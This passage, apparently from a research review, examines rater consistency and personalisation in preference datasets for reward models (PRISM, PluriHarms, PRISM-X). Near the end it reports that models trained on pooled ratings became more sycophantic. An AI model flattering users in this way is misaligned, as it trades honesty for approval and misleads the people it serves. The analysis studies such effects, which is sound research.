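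The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as apparent misreadings of the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. The team selected these cases for their large differences, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on whether the team could imagine a preference behind the scores. PRISM's participants saw up to four opening responses at once, so a plain greeting might have scored 10 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a garbled one.

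The claim about filtering comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by grouping prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for a random set of that rater's scores

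The ratio depends on how much a rater's scores differ between prompts on the same topic, so it isn't a test-retest measure. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, whether the user wants to protect a friend or find a method, has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfect consistency. A rater who gives the first kind of prompt 10 and the second 95 gets a high ratio for telling them apart. High ratios of this kind are more likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues created its prompts by rewriting requests at levels from harmless to clearly harmful.

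The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that difference.

For the verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum, 28 out of 150, but only the 17 flips come from filtering out inconsistent raters. Some of those may be due to chance, because PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline prompts. Splitting the raters at random and counting the flips would show how many to expect by chance.

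The remaining shift could reflect noise or a different view. Careless raters will drift towards the middle of the scale, which makes them look lenient on harmful prompts and strict on harmless ones. More permissive raters should give lower scores on both, as far as the scale allows. Comparing the two halves on the most harmless prompts would help distinguish noise from a different view, and having people rate some prompts twice would help more. If the permissive raters repeat their scores, filtering out those raters replaces the group's judgement with that of its stricter members.

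Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. That is a reason not to screen raters by such traits, but the inconsistent raters could still share an outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back for *PRISM-X*, and 530 took part. When shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 46.8% chose to edit the statement, usually slightly. The statements also describe stated priorities, so the result doesn't show whether participants' implicit weights stayed the same.

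The main experiment gives indirect evidence about the weights. Each participant talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the standard model. Another was trained further on everyone's 2023 ratings, and a third also learned a short numerical code for each participant from their own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

| Version | First response chosen as best | Rating compared with standard model |
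|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training accounts for about three quarters of the gain in ratings. Individual codes added a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100, but their advantage in first choices was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

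One explanation is that people mostly want the same things. Another is that PRISM has too few ratings per person to estimate individual weights well, as the split-half results suggested. People's weights may also have changed since 2023. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could estimate how much weights vary among the 530 participants in each year and how strongly the two years' weights correlate, allowing for estimation error.

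Noise in people's judgements also makes personalisation harder. After each set of conversations, participants both rated and ranked the four models. The highest-rated model was ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

### Strict raters and raters with different weights

PluriHarms seems to provide much stronger evidence for personalisation. Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when given the group's average ratings instead.

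Much of that gain could come from learning how strict each person is. If one rater's scores are always 20 points higher than another's, personalisation will greatly improve the predictions even though both raters weigh every feature of a prompt the same way. The 20-point difference would disappear in a preference pair. A fairer baseline would adjust the group's ratings by each person's average.

Li and colleagues also examined which rater traits predict harm ratings. People with more experience of online toxicity and heavier use of social media gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or liberal people gave lower ones. Traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the regression included combinations of traits. In a separate regression, features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

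The effects of traits are less certain than one might expect from 15,000 ratings, because the traits belong to only 100 people. The main regression uses 13 traits. Even if all of them were irrelevant, they would explain about 13% of the variation between 100 people's averages by chance. If that variation made up 15% of all the variation in ratings, the traits would explain about 2% of the total, nearly the published figure.

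These regressions also describe how strict people are. Differences in weights appear when a trait changes the effect of a feature. For example, Li and colleagues found that the effect of child harm on ratings varied with political affiliation, but they describe such interactions as small. PluriHarms therefore gives better evidence that raters differ in strictness than that they make different trade-offs.

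Whether a pooled weight describes any individual rater depends on how raters' weights are spread around it. Chen and colleagues estimate that most people in PRISM share the average preference for longer answers, so the pooled weight at least has the right direction for them. But this estimate assumes that the weights follow a bell curve. If half the raters had a weight of 0 and half had a weight of 0.46, the average would still be 0.23, but no rater would have that weight. If raters' weights have opposite signs, as in the earlier example, the average can be zero even when every rater cares about the criterion.

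### Unstable answers, stable averages

A developer could reply that none of this matters much to a reward model. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and that each choice is an independent draw with no settled preference behind it. Two choices on the same pair would match only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Yet in 10,000 choices, the share for the longer answer would almost certainly fall between 59% and 61%, and a new sample would give nearly the same result. The reward model learns this average, which stays stable even though each rater's choices vary.

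Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that picking A in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference worth training on. PRISM-X provides practical support, since a model trained on pooled ratings from 2023 pleased the same people in 2025. Those people still favoured longer answers, and an extra 100 characters multiplied by 1.57 the odds that they would choose a first response.

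Random mistakes don't undermine the reply either. If 20% of labels flip at random, a 60% preference becomes 56% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Like other evenly spread noise, these flips hardly change the ratios between small weights. When Wu flipped 10% of hh-rlhf's labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

The reply is weaker when mistakes are concentrated on certain pairs. Wu also flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, and the reward model's signal nearly disappeared. Flipping all of these labels is harsher than ordinary instability, because a rater who can't decide would get about half of the pairs right. But pairs in which criteria conflict are often close calls, so unstable choices could make the trade-offs harder to infer without affecting easy comparisons.

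Averaging also preserves any bias that raters share. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two prompts in PluriHarms that ask how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously, one by "ignoring alarms" and the other by "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Across about 90 people, the first averaged 79.6 for harm and the second 64.7. If the requests are equivalent, as one researcher judged, adding raters would only make the estimate of the wording's effect more precise. Two other pairs of equivalent prompts differed by about a point or less, so wording does not always have such an effect.

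A stable average weight also doesn't show that raters would endorse it. In PRISM-X, participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher than others of the same length, and the models trained on their earlier ratings were more sycophantic than the other models. The average weight on sycophancy may be reproducible, but a developer would still have to ask people whether they want an assistant that flatters them.
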